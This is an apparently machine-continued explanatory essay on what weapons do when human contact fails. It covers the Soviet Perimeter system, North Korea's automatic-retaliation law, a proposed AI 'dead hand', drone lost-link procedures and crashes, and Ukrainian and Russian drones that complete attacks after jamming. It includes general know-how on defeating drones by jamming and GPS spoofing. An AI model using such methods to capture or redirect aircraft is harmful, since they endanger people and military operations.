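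An incident from the mid-1970s offers some evidence against him. A technical malfunction sent an automatic order to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces. One division obeyed and raised its readiness, but the others recognized the order as a mistake. Podvig, who takes the story from a book by Yarynich, called the order an erroneous preliminary command in his 2026 article. But he had explained in his 2025 paper that Yarynich used that term in a different sense. The order told units to go on alert, as they would in a crisis, and did not enable a launch. The commanders who ignored it therefore refused something much less serious than a nuclear strike.

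They could doubt the order because nothing else pointed to a war. Stanislav Petrov also had reason to doubt what he was seeing on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. He judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real American attack to involve far more missiles and partly because the satellite system was new and its reliability was in question. Podvig thinks that others would probably have reached the same conclusion without him, and that at worst the leadership would have sent the preliminary command.

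An officer in the reserve bunker would have much less reason for doubt than Petrov had. By the time his red light came on, the leadership would already have sent the preliminary command, the lines to Moscow would be down and the detectors would have registered explosions. All the context that helped Petrov disbelieve his screen would favour launching, and the officer would have nobody to ask.

Command rockets also take the decision away from the scattered commanders who proved so sceptical in the 1970s. This may make a launch on a false order less likely. Suppose thirty commanders could each launch on a false order, and each independently had a one in thirty chance of obeying it. The chance that at least one would fire is about 64%, and one would be enough to start a nuclear war. If a single officer with the same chance of obeying decides for everybody, the risk of any launch falls to about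 3%, but if he obeys, every surviving missile will be launched.

Podvig worries more about automation at an earlier stage, when computers process the early-warning data and leaders decide whether to send the preliminary command. In 1983 the first alarm apparently travelled up the entire chain of command automatically, before Petrov gave his opinion. People who have only minutes to respond to such an alarm may do so as automatically as a computer would.

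### Whether it calmed the leaders

The Soviet Union didn't tell the United States or even its own arms negotiators about Perimeter. This puzzled Thompson, since a threat of automatic retaliation would seem to work only if the enemy knows about it. The Soviets were habitually secretive and worried that the Americans would find a way to disable the system. But in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), Thompson says the more interesting reason is that they built it "to deter themselves".

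The argument for Perimeter is that it relieved a Soviet leader of having to decide within minutes whether to fire. Korobushin said that radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact. Sending a launch order to every site took 13 seconds, which left the leadership a little over ten minutes to decide. A leader who expected the attack to destroy his means of retaliation would have felt that he had to fire in that time or never. If he trusted Perimeter, he could send the preliminary command and wait to see whether the alarm was false, because a real attack would bring retaliation even if it killed him. According to Thompson, in *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, Yarynich said, "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military."

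How much a backup system raises the threshold for striking, *W*/(*W* + *F*), depends on how likely the leader thinks it is to work. Suppose he thinks that launching on a false alarm (*W*) and failing to answer a real attack (*F*) would be equally bad. Without a backup, he should fire as soon as he thinks an attack is more likely than not. If he gives the backup a 90% chance of retaliating later, holding fire during a real attack becomes only a tenth as bad, and the threshold rises from 50% to 91%. If he gives it only a 20% chance, the threshold rises to 56%.

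The calming effect therefore depends on the leaders' confidence in the system, and witnesses disagree about how confident they were. Surikov told Hines that well-informed Soviet leaders did not believe their forces could ride out an attack and respond effectively, and that the basic plan was therefore to strike first. By contrast, Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission since the 1960s, wrote in notes published by Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces that the leadership could order even its fastest form of retaliation "only after first nuclear explosions" on the country's territory.

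Khromov and Surikov may both have been right, since Khromov was defining the official procedure and Surikov was describing what people privately believed. If so, the procedure allowed leaders to wait, but some of them did not trust the forces they would have to rely on if they did. The claim that designers built Perimeter to calm their own side also rests mainly on interviews given long afterwards by people who had some reason to present a doomsday system favorably.

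The best-known objection, that a secret threat deters nobody, comes from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which also gave the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) its title. The objection is right about deterring the Americans, and Belyakov's proposal addressed it by notifying the adversary when the automatic mode went on. But the system could restrain the Soviet leaders just as well in secret, because only they had to know about it.

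Announcing the system might not have helped much in any case. When the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, it met considerable scepticism.

The other objection is that such a system could turn an accident into a nuclear war. For that to happen, the leadership would have to send the preliminary command, contact would have to fail and the detectors would have to register an explosion. But in a crisis, the preliminary command could stay in force for a long time. Vitalii Kataev, a former Central Committee official who joined in Korobushin's interview, said that his department had regarded the early 1980s as "a pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night. If leaders had kept the system activated throughout that period, it would have been active for years.

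The system could also mistake a real nuclear explosion for the start of a war, since a weapon might go off by accident or another country might fire a single missile by mistake. Surviving Soviet leaders could have chosen not to retaliate. If the explosion destroyed Moscow, that choice would fall to officers in a bunker, who had a procedure for launching everything and no contact with anyone who could explain what had happened.

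### North Korea's law of 2022

North Korea has published the kind of retaliation plan that the Soviet Union kept secret. A law passed in September 2022 gives the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, all decisive powers over nuclear weapons. It also provides that if an enemy attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance. South Korea had talked openly of striking the North's leadership in a war, so Kim had good reason to make it known that killing him would not prevent retaliation.

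The condition is far looser than Perimeter's. It does not require a nuclear explosion, and an attack can endanger a command system without destroying it. A conventional missile that landed near a command bunker might meet it, and so might a cyberattack.

The law does not describe any sensors or command rockets, and "automatically" may only mean that officers should carry out standing orders without waiting to hear from Kim. That would be predelegation with the response already chosen, much like a British letter that orders retaliation. An enemy cannot tell whether officers or machines would order the launch, so both arrangements may deter equally well. The machine carries a greater risk of accident, because an officer might notice that the telephone line had failed in a storm.

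The arrangement also reduces the danger of predelegation, which gives usable nuclear weapons to generals the ruler may fear. Because the rule operates only after an attack on the command system, Kim can threaten retaliation even if he is killed and still keep all the authority while he lives. Some danger remains, since somebody must still have the physical means to launch without him.

### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

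In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* on the website War on the Rocks. They argued that faster and stealthier missiles were shrinking the time a president would have to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. They proposed a system based on artificial intelligence that would detect an attack and direct the American response, using decisions the president had made beforehand.

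Despite the name, Lowther and McGiffin wanted a system that would act earlier than Perimeter. It had to be fast enough to act within the warning time, when the evidence is weaker and a mistake is easier to make, whereas the Soviet system was meant to let leaders wait until nuclear weapons had exploded.

The central question is whether the United States needs to respond that fast. Its submarines at sea would be hard for an enemy to find and could retaliate hours or days after an attack. Supporters of a dead hand can reply that the president and the communication links are more vulnerable than the submarines, and that surviving weapons are useless if no order reaches them. That is a real problem, but the American command aircraft and rockets were built to solve it, and better versions would not require anyone to act on a warning alone.

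Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea the following month. He said nobody supported bringing AI into the Defense Department more strongly than he did, but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause.

A system that learns from examples would also have very few to learn from. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that nuclear war, unlike Go, offers no chance to improve through repeated play. The historical record contains false alarms caused by a rising moon, a failed switch and a 46-cent chip, but no real missile attack on the United States. A program trained on those alarms could get every one right by never reporting an attack. To teach it to recognize one, engineers would have to use simulated attacks, and the program would be only as good as their guesses about what a real attack would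 look like.

The two authors renewed their proposal in 2024, by which time several governments had begun to promise the opposite.

### Promises of human control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment. China partly did so that November, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

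The US Congress followed in December 2024 with a statement of policy in the annual defence act that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. A year later the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control, although the United States and Russia voted against it.

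Except for the American statute, these are political commitments, and none of them comes with inspections. They also leave room for a system much like Perimeter. A leader who switches on an automatic mode at the start of a crisis has made a human decision, and could claim that the later launch merely carried it out. The Lima wording does not rule this out, because it refers to "the decision" as if there were only one. The 2022 wording is stricter. It covers the actions that inform a decision, including the early-warning stage that worries Podvig. It also covers the actions that execute the decision, so it seems to require a person to carry out the launch.

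A promise to keep launch under an officer's control would be very hard to verify. If Khalin is right, the same command post can work in either mode, so an inspector who found an officer on duty there would not know whether the system could launch without him.

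## Drones that hold, return or ditch when the link drops

Before each flight, the crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, plans what the aircraft will do if they lose contact with it. The US Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023) requires crews to plan the setup of this "emergency mission", along with weather and fuel. Crews must also brief each other on it at handover. The pilot stores the route in the aircraft, which should fly it without help if the link fails.

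Strategic Air Command's bombers flew home so that they would not start a war by mistake. A drone that loses contact is often only doing surveillance, and its return route is meant mainly to save the aircraft and keep it away from airliners, houses and borders.

### An hour over the ditch point

A US military plan, *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, sets out what the RQ-7B Shadow, a propeller-driven reconnaissance drone, does when it loses its link. The drone first waits 15 seconds, during which it would cover about 540 metres at 130 kilometres an hour. It then flies straight to the Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point, which the crew entered in the mission plan before launch. It flies at 2,000 feet above the ground or its assigned altitude, whichever is lower, and circles when it arrives. If the link has not come back after an hour, the drone stops its engine and opens a parachute.

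The parachute system works only between 500 and 2,000 feet, so the drone waits within that range, where it can come down at any time. It stops its engine before opening the parachute because a running engine could damage the parachute. The crew knows in advance where the drone may land, so they can choose an empty area.

The hour of circling gives the crew time to repair their equipment or try another control station, but it also uses fuel. If a crew keeps the Shadow over a target until its tank is nearly empty and the link then drops, the aircraft may not reach the ditch point.

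The plan has a separate procedure for a failure of two-way communications when the crew can still control the drone. If the failure happens before launch, the drone stays on the runway. If it happens in flight, the crew sends the drone to the same holding point and lands it themselves if they cannot restore communications. The plan also covers a "fly-away", in which the drone goes off on its own. The crew must report its last known position, direction and altitude and how long its fuel will last, so that air traffic controllers can work out how far it could still fly.

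### What air traffic controllers need to know

Air traffic controllers also need to know that nobody is steering the drone. Some drones signal this automatically by switching their transponder, the radio that identifies an aircraft on radar, to code 7400. The FAA's *5-2-9 Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice to American controllers, reserved that code for drones that have lost their link. A controller who sees the code looks up the drone's procedure in its flight permit and clears a path for it. If the drone departs from the procedure, the controller treats this as an emergency.

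In 2016 the Global Hawk still signalled a lost link with 7600, the transponder code for a failed radio. This is a poor substitute for a dedicated lost-link code, because a crewed aircraft with a failed radio still has a pilot who can look out of the window.

A controller cannot tell from either code where the drone will go. The FAA asked in its notice that each procedure include at least a route, altitudes, places to circle, communications steps and points for ending the flight, but it did not standardize the procedures. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* (2012), a graduate project for the research organization MITRE, found that different makers and operators used different procedures, which made drones harder for controllers to predict.

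In *UAS Contingency Management*, Fern, Rorie and Shively of NASA's Ames Research Center tested whether the differences mattered. Twelve retired air traffic controllers managed a busy simulated sector in Southern California with one drone in it, modelled on the Predator, an older and smaller relative of the Reaper. Each controller handled five versions of the scenario twice. In one, nothing went wrong. In three others, the drone lost its link and either turned back after one minute, turned back after eight, or stayed on its route and changed altitude. In the fifth, it kept its link but made an emergency landing because of falling oil pressure.

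The researchers found no significant effect on safety, efficiency or workload, but 12 people are too few to rule one out. Aircraft came too close to each other an average of 0.83 times per run when the drone turned back after a minute and 0.46 times when it made the emergency landing, a difference that could be due to chance. The drone's operator also used a script to contact the controllers as soon as the problem appeared. Real operators may not do so as promptly.

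In a later FAA experiment, controllers learned the drone's route either one or four minutes after the code 7400 appeared (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020, *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements*). The drone then made its first turn either two or four minutes later. Controllers received the route on paper from a manager, by voice from the drone's pilot, or automatically on their screens.

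Controllers said they could wait four minutes to learn the drone's new route but preferred to wait one minute. They wanted at least four minutes between learning the route and seeing the drone turn. When they had only two minutes, the drone often began turning before they had entered the route in the computer. They strongly preferred to receive the route automatically.

The researchers advised sending the route within two minutes and allowing at least four more minutes before any turn, particularly where controllers have no automatic help. The two-minute figure is a compromise, since the experiment tested one and four minutes, but not two. The four-minute figure has better support because the late computer entries back up what the controllers said.

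A drone following this advice could fly on for six minutes after signalling that it had lost its link. At 110 knots, the speed of NASA's simulated Predator, it would travel 11 nautical miles, or about 20 kilometres. The delay helps a controller in California, but near a front line the drone could fly into enemy air defences. The Shadow can turn after 15 seconds because its plan keeps it inside its assigned airspace.

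### The same choices on small drones

Owners of small drones choose the default from a settings menu. PX4 is an open-source autopilot program whose *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* ranks the possible responses by severity, from doing nothing, through holding, returning and landing, to stopping the motors or shutting down the flight controls. ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot program, has separate instructions for drones with several rotors (*Radio Failsafe*) and for fixed-wing aircraft (*Plane Failsafe Function*). The American drone maker Skydio (2024) describes the procedure for its X10.

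| Autopilot | First response | If contact stays lost | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PX4 | Usually holds for a set time | Does what the owner chose, such as return or land | The owner can make it ignore the loss in certain flight modes |
| ArduPilot, several rotors | Waits for the timeout | Returns, lands or does nothing, as the owner chose | Stops its motors if it has landed; can finish a landing or an automatic mission |
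| ArduPilot, fixed wing | Circles, unless the owner changes this or it is on an automatic mission | Returns to its launch point, with the same exceptions | Finishes an automatic landing despite a short loss |
| Skydio X10 | Continues an automatic task, or hovers if someone was flying it by hand | Returns or hovers, as the operator chose | None listed |

A fixed-wing aircraft circles because it cannot hover, and ArduPilot's developers add that turning may help its antenna pick up the signal again.

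If a drone running PX4 has two failures at once, it takes the more severe response. Suppose an owner sets the drone to return if it loses the hand controller and to land if it loses the ground station. A jammer that blocks both will make it land where it is, even if that is on the enemy's side of the front.

A drone can also carry on even if nobody chose that default. Some cheap radio receivers respond to a lost signal by repeating the last position of the control sticks. The autopilot cannot detect the lost link because these signals look like normal commands. Even with a good receiver, a drone running PX4 follows the last stick position until the signal-loss timeout expires, so PX4's developers advise keeping that timeout short.

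The best response also depends on the stage of the flight. On the ground, the safe choice is to stop the motors. ArduPilot's developers warn that a plane set to react to a lost ground station might start its motor while someone is standing beside it. High in the air, a drone has time to circle. Just before touchdown, an aircraft that can land itself may be safer finishing the landing than turning away to go home, but one that needs a pilot to land is probably safer climbing away.

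### A Reaper lost when its link came back

The Reaper is programmed to climb away when it loses its link. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a crash at Kanoya Air Base in Japan on 22 August 2023 describes a Reaper that lost its link three seconds after touching down. The pilot had just pulled the throttle back to idle, as the procedure required. The aircraft detected the loss, went to full power and took off again.

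Six seconds after the Reaper left the ground again, the link came back and the pilot regained control. His throttle was still at idle, so the engine went to idle. The Reaper stalled four seconds later. The pilot then pushed the throttle fully forward but also raised the nose steeply, which made the stall worse. The aircraft hit the runway 33 seconds after its first touchdown, which had been normal. Nobody was hurt, but the Air Force lost a $21.5 million aircraft.

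The default had worked until the return of contact overrode it. The crew should have set the throttle to match the automatic climb or switched off their ground antenna, which would have left the autopilot in control. The investigators blamed the lost link and the crew's failure to follow this procedure. But the design also seems poor, because a radio signal lasting a few seconds was enough to switch control of the aircraft from the autopilot to a wrongly set throttle.

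ArduPilot's multi-rotor software avoids this by continuing its lost-link response until the pilot deliberately changes the flight mode. This delays the pilot when they need control at once. Its fixed-wing software returns to the previous flight mode automatically after a short loss, but waits for the pilot after a long one.

A Predator crashed in March 2016 after similar confusion. According to Air Combat Command, the part of the Air Force responsible for these aircraft, the crew lost the link, then regained control but misunderstood how the flight controls were set.

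### Locking the weapons while the aircraft flies on

An armed drone that flies home passes over friendly troops and may land on a friendly runway. Military safety engineers treat losing contact with an unmanned vehicle, losing control of its weapons, and having it return to base in an unsafe state as separate hazards. The aircraft and its weapons can therefore have different defaults. A Reaper has to keep flying when the link drops, but its missiles do not have to stay ready to fire.

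On a Predator, one crew member on the ground flies the aircraft and another operates the sensors and weapons. If firing always requires a new command from them, losing the link locks the weapons. The case is harder when the crew has already armed a missile before contact fails. If the missile stayed armed on the flight home, one more fault or one forged command could fire it. Designers can prevent this by giving the weapons their own timeout that locks them again.

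That timeout can be much shorter than the one for flight. Suppose, with invented figures, that the missiles lock after two seconds of silence and the aircraft turns for home after 15. A three-second interruption would lock the missiles without disturbing the flight, and the crew would only have to arm them again. Usually the delay would do little harm, but if soldiers under fire were waiting for the missile, some could die. An enemy could also keep the drone from firing by jamming the link for two seconds at a time.

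The US Air Force has been testing two uncrewed fighters, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, which it wants to fly with crewed jets. Separate defaults for flight and weapons are more attractive for these aircraft, because they would be of little use if they returned to base after every interruption. With its weapons locked, such an aircraft could stay in formation or fly to a meeting point until a person regained contact, though the crewed jet would meanwhile be relying on an aircraft that could not fire.

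An armed uncrewed ship could stop if its link dropped, which no fixed-wing aircraft can do in the air. But a stationary ship is easy to board. In August 2022 an Iranian vessel began towing an unarmed American sailing drone in the Persian Gulf and released it only after the US Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter. If the drone had carried missiles, a lock might have prevented the Iranians from firing them, but not from taking them away to study.

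If a drone crashes after losing its link, its locked weapons fall with it. According to the US Air Force (2009), a Predator carrying one Hellfire missile lost its return link on 20 April 2009, did not go back to its base and crashed. Searchers recovered the wreckage the next day, downwind of the aircraft's last reported position.

### Aircraft that did not follow the plan

Accident boards investigate drones that crash, but not those that lose contact and return safely. Their reports are therefore good evidence of how return rules fail, but they can't reliably show how often the rules work.

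A Fire Scout, an unmanned US Navy helicopter, had a fault in its return software. On 2 August 2010, its operators lost contact with it about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that the Navy had programmed it to return to base, but it flew northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington. *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (The Register, 2010) quoted a Navy captain as saying it went about 23 miles off course. A Navy spokesman told CBS News, in *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, that it was still about 40 miles from the city.

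The operators regained control by switching to another ground station. The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the helicopter depart from its programmed procedure, and according to The Register, an operator's action also contributed. The Navy's Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours by then, but ordinary flights do not test the return software. To find the fault beforehand, the Navy would have had to cut the link repeatedly under different conditions.

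On 13 September 2009 a Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan stopped responding and headed for the border. Its emergency mission should have kept it on a route its pilot had chosen. The US Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* says only that a manned aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring it down when it stayed on course to leave the country. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), drawing on leaked documents reported by The New York Times, reports that an F-15E fighter hit the Reaper's engine with a missile before the drone could enter Tajikistan. The ground crew regained control at the last minute and steered it into a mountainside.

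Neither account explains why the Reaper did not turn back. It might have had the wrong route stored, failed to detect that it had lost contact, or been unable to steer. The fighter served as a second fail-safe that did not depend on the Reaper's own equipment, but it worked only because a base was close enough to send one.

Two Predators lost contact within two weeks of each other in 2017. The first crashed on 21 August. A US Air Force *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* found that it should have flown its emergency mission, but there was no evidence that it had attempted to. The manufacturer examined the wreck and concluded that the main control module, a critical part of the flight controls, had most likely failed. That failure would have both cut the link and prevented the aircraft from flying its emergency mission. Mechanics had installed the module six days earlier,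 after the previous one malfunctioned during routine checks.

The second Predator vanished on 4 September, about 16 hours into its mission. A new crew had been in the cockpit for less than a minute when they lost the video and the command link. The aircraft was flying normally at 13,000 feet and should have started its preset route. According to the US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, radar operators and the crew of a nearby fighter searched along that route but could not locate it with certainty. Nobody found the wreckage, and the board could not explain why the link had failed.

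The timing makes the crew change look suspicious, but the investigators found no problem with the crew or the cockpit. A failed control module would fit the facts, as it did in August. So would a sudden structural failure, or a wrong route that took the aircraft outside the search area. Without the aircraft, we cannot know whether the return rule failed or never had a chance to work.

The Air Force can also jam its own drones. On 6 May 2017, a Reaper was on final approach when a second Reaper on the ground, with its transmitter set to high power, drowned out the signals the first was sending back. Air Combat Command reported that the crew failed to restore the link and that the aircraft flew on until it ran out of fuel. A drone that can circle but can't land without its crew will eventually crash unless the link is restored.

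### The S-70 over Kostyantynivka

On 5 October 2024 a Russian S-70 Okhotnik, a stealth combat drone as big as a fighter jet, came down near Kostyantynivka in eastern Ukraine. Video appeared to show a crewed Russian jet shooting it down. The jet was apparently a Su-57, according to the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*, but Jennings, writing in *Ukraine conflict* for the defence publisher Janes, could not confirm the type from the footage.

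The Russian government made no official comment at the time, and it is unclear what the S-70 was supposed to do if it lost contact. Any sensible return rule would have turned it away from the front. Analysts suspected the Russians had lost control of it, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming. Unnamed Russian defence officials said it had malfunctioned on a test flight and the accompanying jet had shot it down for safety. Jennings notes that the wreck carried munitions, which suggests it was on a combat mission rather than a test, though it could still have malfunctioned.

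The Ukrainian aviation expert Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi told the BBC that the jet may have been relaying signals from a ground station to extend the drone's range. If so, the jet was part of the control link as well as the backup for when that link failed. Shooting down the S-70 kept the Ukrainians from getting an intact aircraft, but they recovered the wreckage, including what appeared to be part of a glide bomb.

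### Iran and the RQ-170

In December 2011 Iran displayed a captured American RQ-170 stealth reconnaissance drone that looked almost undamaged. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that his side had jammed the control link to force the drone onto autopilot. He said they then sent it false satellite navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its home base in Afghanistan.

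If this is true, the Iranians used the return rule to steer the aircraft. After the link failed, the drone flew by its calculated position instead of the pilot's commands, so they could redirect it with false position data and did not need to break the encryption on those commands.

American officials said the RQ-170 had malfunctioned. Fern and colleagues also cite it as a case in which a drone did not follow its lost-link procedure as the crew expected. In the Iranian account, the drone followed the procedure exactly, but its position reading was wrong.

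The aircraft's condition suggests a fairly gentle landing, which fits the Iranian story, but a faulty drone could also have glided down without a hard impact. Iran covered the underside when it showed the aircraft on television. The engineer said the belly was damaged because the landing site and the home base were at slightly different altitudes, but a crash landing would also have damaged it.

There are also technical reasons to doubt that Iran forged the drone's navigation signals. American military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to forge than civilian ones. Military drones also usually carry motion sensors that track their position without satellites, so a sudden false satellite reading should conflict with the sensor data. In 2012 researchers from the University of Texas used false satellite signals to mislead a small unmanned helicopter that relied on civilian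 signals. Their test made the general method credible but did not show that it would have worked on an RQ-170. Iran certainly captured the drone, but whether it did so by forging signals remains unproven.

One defence is to give the drone another way to find its position. Skydio's X10 can use its cameras to return to a known place when satellite navigation fails. This backup also helps against simple jamming, which may be enough to capture a small drone. A drone running PX4 needs to know its position to return home, so if an enemy blocks both the control link and satellite navigation, the drone may have to land where it is, and the enemy can then pick it up.

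## Drones that complete an attack after the link drops

If a drone goes home whenever it loses contact, the enemy can trigger that default at will with a jammer, which can then protect a tank about as well as an anti-aircraft gun and needs no ammunition. Strategic Air Command could accept this weakness in its turnaround rule because an unwanted nuclear attack would have been far worse than a missed one. An army that sends a drone after a single truck has less to fear from a mistaken attack, and it loses a great deal if any truck with a jammer can turn its drones away.

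*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by the American think tank CSIS, describes two kinds of Russian jammer. Portable devices block signals within 200 to 300 metres of valuable equipment, and larger ones with powerful generators disrupt signals over much wider areas. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses 300 metres in about 11 seconds, so a portable jammer no longer protects the equipment if the drone can steer itself for that long.

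Jamming is the main reason designers have moved towards drones that continue an attack by default when the link drops, but hills and buildings can also block the signal, especially when the drone comes down low to attack. Even with a working link, video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late. A vehicle travelling at 80 kilometres an hour moves 44 to 67 metres in that time.

### What the drone does alone

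The Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small Ukrainian drone, finishes attacks on targets that its pilot has chosen. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test near Kyiv in which the pilot selected an old car with one of the maker's employees at the wheel. When a red flash showed that the drone had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick, and the drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to the car. In this technique, called terminal guidance, the onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres, which is more than enough to cross a 300-metre circle of jamming.

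Ukraine's long-range drones fly a planned route to a fixed target such as an oil refinery. They have to cross a strip of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border. According to CSIS, a route usually has more than 1,000 waypoints, and the drone finds its position by comparing camera images with stored maps. Some drones still need a person for the final approach. In early 2025, operators of the Lyutyi, a drone often used against refineries, flew most of it by hand, and Ukrainian officials would not say how the operators kept contact.

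A drone flying a planned route can attack long after the order is given. At an assumed 150 kilometres an hour, it takes more than eight hours to reach a target 1,250 kilometres away. A refinery will still be there, but by then a new shift of workers may have arrived, or the two governments may have agreed a ceasefire.

When a drone chooses a new target after losing contact, a person has set only an area to search or a type of object to attack, and software selects the particular object. The term "carry-on default" fits this case less well, because the last order did not identify what the drone would hit.

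It can be hard to tell whether a drone is finishing an attack or choosing a target. Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, quoted a Ukrainian pilot, call sign Mex, whose guidance system could recognize cars and motorcycles. He seems to have meant that he could mark a car roughly from two or three kilometres away and the system would correct his aim. That is useful when there is one car on an empty road, but if there are two, the software might select the wrong one, and the pilot cannot correct it once the link has dropped.

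Some drones can also keep flying without attacking anything. Drone makers told CSIS that a guidance unit called the VGI-9 was among the most widely used. A pilot who encounters jamming can use it to hold the drone's height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area. CSIS calls this a "fail-safe" because it keeps the drone from crashing. The bomber planners used the term to mean nearly the opposite, a rule that ended the attack.

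### How much terminal guidance helps

Neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army publishes what share of its drones it loses to jamming. Researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. They named Russian electronic warfare as one cause, but the total also included drones lost for other reasons.

Hit rates are easier to find, but they come from people fighting the war or selling the equipment. The Christian Science Monitor reported figures that a Ukrainian official gave Reuters in July 2024, and CSIS later got figures from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers. Both sets of figures are for first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera.

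| Drones | Reported hit rate | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Most units, mid-2024 | 30–50% | A Ukrainian official |
| New pilots, mid-2024 | As low as 10% | The same official |
| Most missions, early 2025 | 10–15% | Ukrainian drone operators |
| Highly skilled pilots, early 2025 | 30–50% | Ukrainian drone operators |
| Drones that steer themselves to the target | 70–80% | CSIS, from interviews with soldiers and makers |

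In its main comparison, CSIS puts the hit rate at 10 to 20% without self-steering and 70 to 80% with it. A unit therefore needs five to ten drones for each hit without self-steering and fewer than two with it, which fits CSIS's statement that one or two drones can often do the work of eight or nine. CSIS also says self-steering makes success three to four times as likely, but the ratio between its two hit rates could be anywhere from 3.5 to 8. For a skilled pilot who already hits half his targets, self-steering could raise the hit rate by only about half.

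None of these figures comes from a trial in which similar pilots attacked similar targets with and without guidance. Units may save their guided drones for the clearest targets. The 70–80% may also leave out drones that Russian jammers stopped before the pilot could lock on. The official had predicted about 80% in 2024, so some later interviewees may have been repeating that prediction.

Terminal guidance probably helps a great deal. Mex said he "simply could not" have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without it. But it also corrects for clumsy flying and delayed video, so not all of the improvement comes from the default of continuing the attack after the link drops.

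### The airfield attack of June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian air bases with small drones hidden in trucks. The SBU's head, Vasyl Maliuk, later said that each operator had a specific aircraft to attack and a model of the terrain on the way to it, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

Some drones lost contact on the way. In a statement quoted by Janes, the SBU said that these drones "switched to performing a mission using artificial intelligence" and followed a planned route. When they reached a designated target, their warheads went off automatically. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) says the drones used ArduPilot, a hobbyist autopilot program, which let them stay on course when pilots temporarily lost the signal. It also cites reports that the Ukrainians had trained software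 on old Russian aircraft in museums to find the planes' weak spots.

The SBU was describing its own success and did not say how many drones lost contact or how many of those hit an aircraft. Its statement is good evidence that the planners had prepared for a lost link, but weak evidence of how well the preparation worked.

Continuing an attack after the link drops suits strikes on parked bombers, because the bombers seldom move and few civilians go near them. If the Russians had moved one that morning, a drone relying on its route would have hit an empty parking space. A drone that recognized aircraft by shape might have hit the bomber next to it, an outcome the SBU would have accepted. At an airfield shared by soldiers and civilians, a drone that switched targets in this way could destroy an airliner.

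### Ukrainian accounts from 2026

Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with some AI features in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. Trench Art, a military news site, dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones. People in the industry told Reuters in November 2025 that the software often still needed improvement and that its performance depended on battlefield conditions, so Trench Art's claim that the technology "largely solved" the jamming problem seems too strong.

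Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment and a former drone operator, told Business Insider that the Hornet attack drone can lose its Starlink satellite link to its operator during sharp turns or steep dives, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). This problem would exist even without jamming, and a default that ended the attack when the link dropped would tend to take effect just as the drone was about to hit its target. Zhluktenko stressed that an operator still chooses the target.

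Another reason for self-steering, according to Mykyta Rozhkov of the drone maker Frontline Robotics, is that one operator can control more drones at once. This makes a working link a weaker safeguard, because an operator with ten drones in the air cannot watch every attack to the end and may not notice when he should call one off.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation in which Ukrainian officials and drone experts concluded that nobody had been flying the drone. They believe operators programmed it to fly to the station, where its software was to pick the final target, probably the propane tanks.

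According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), the drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get around a block of flats, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. The immediate cause of the deaths was therefore a failure to avoid a building. A drone flying to fixed coordinates could also have hit it, but a pilot with a working video link might have steered away.

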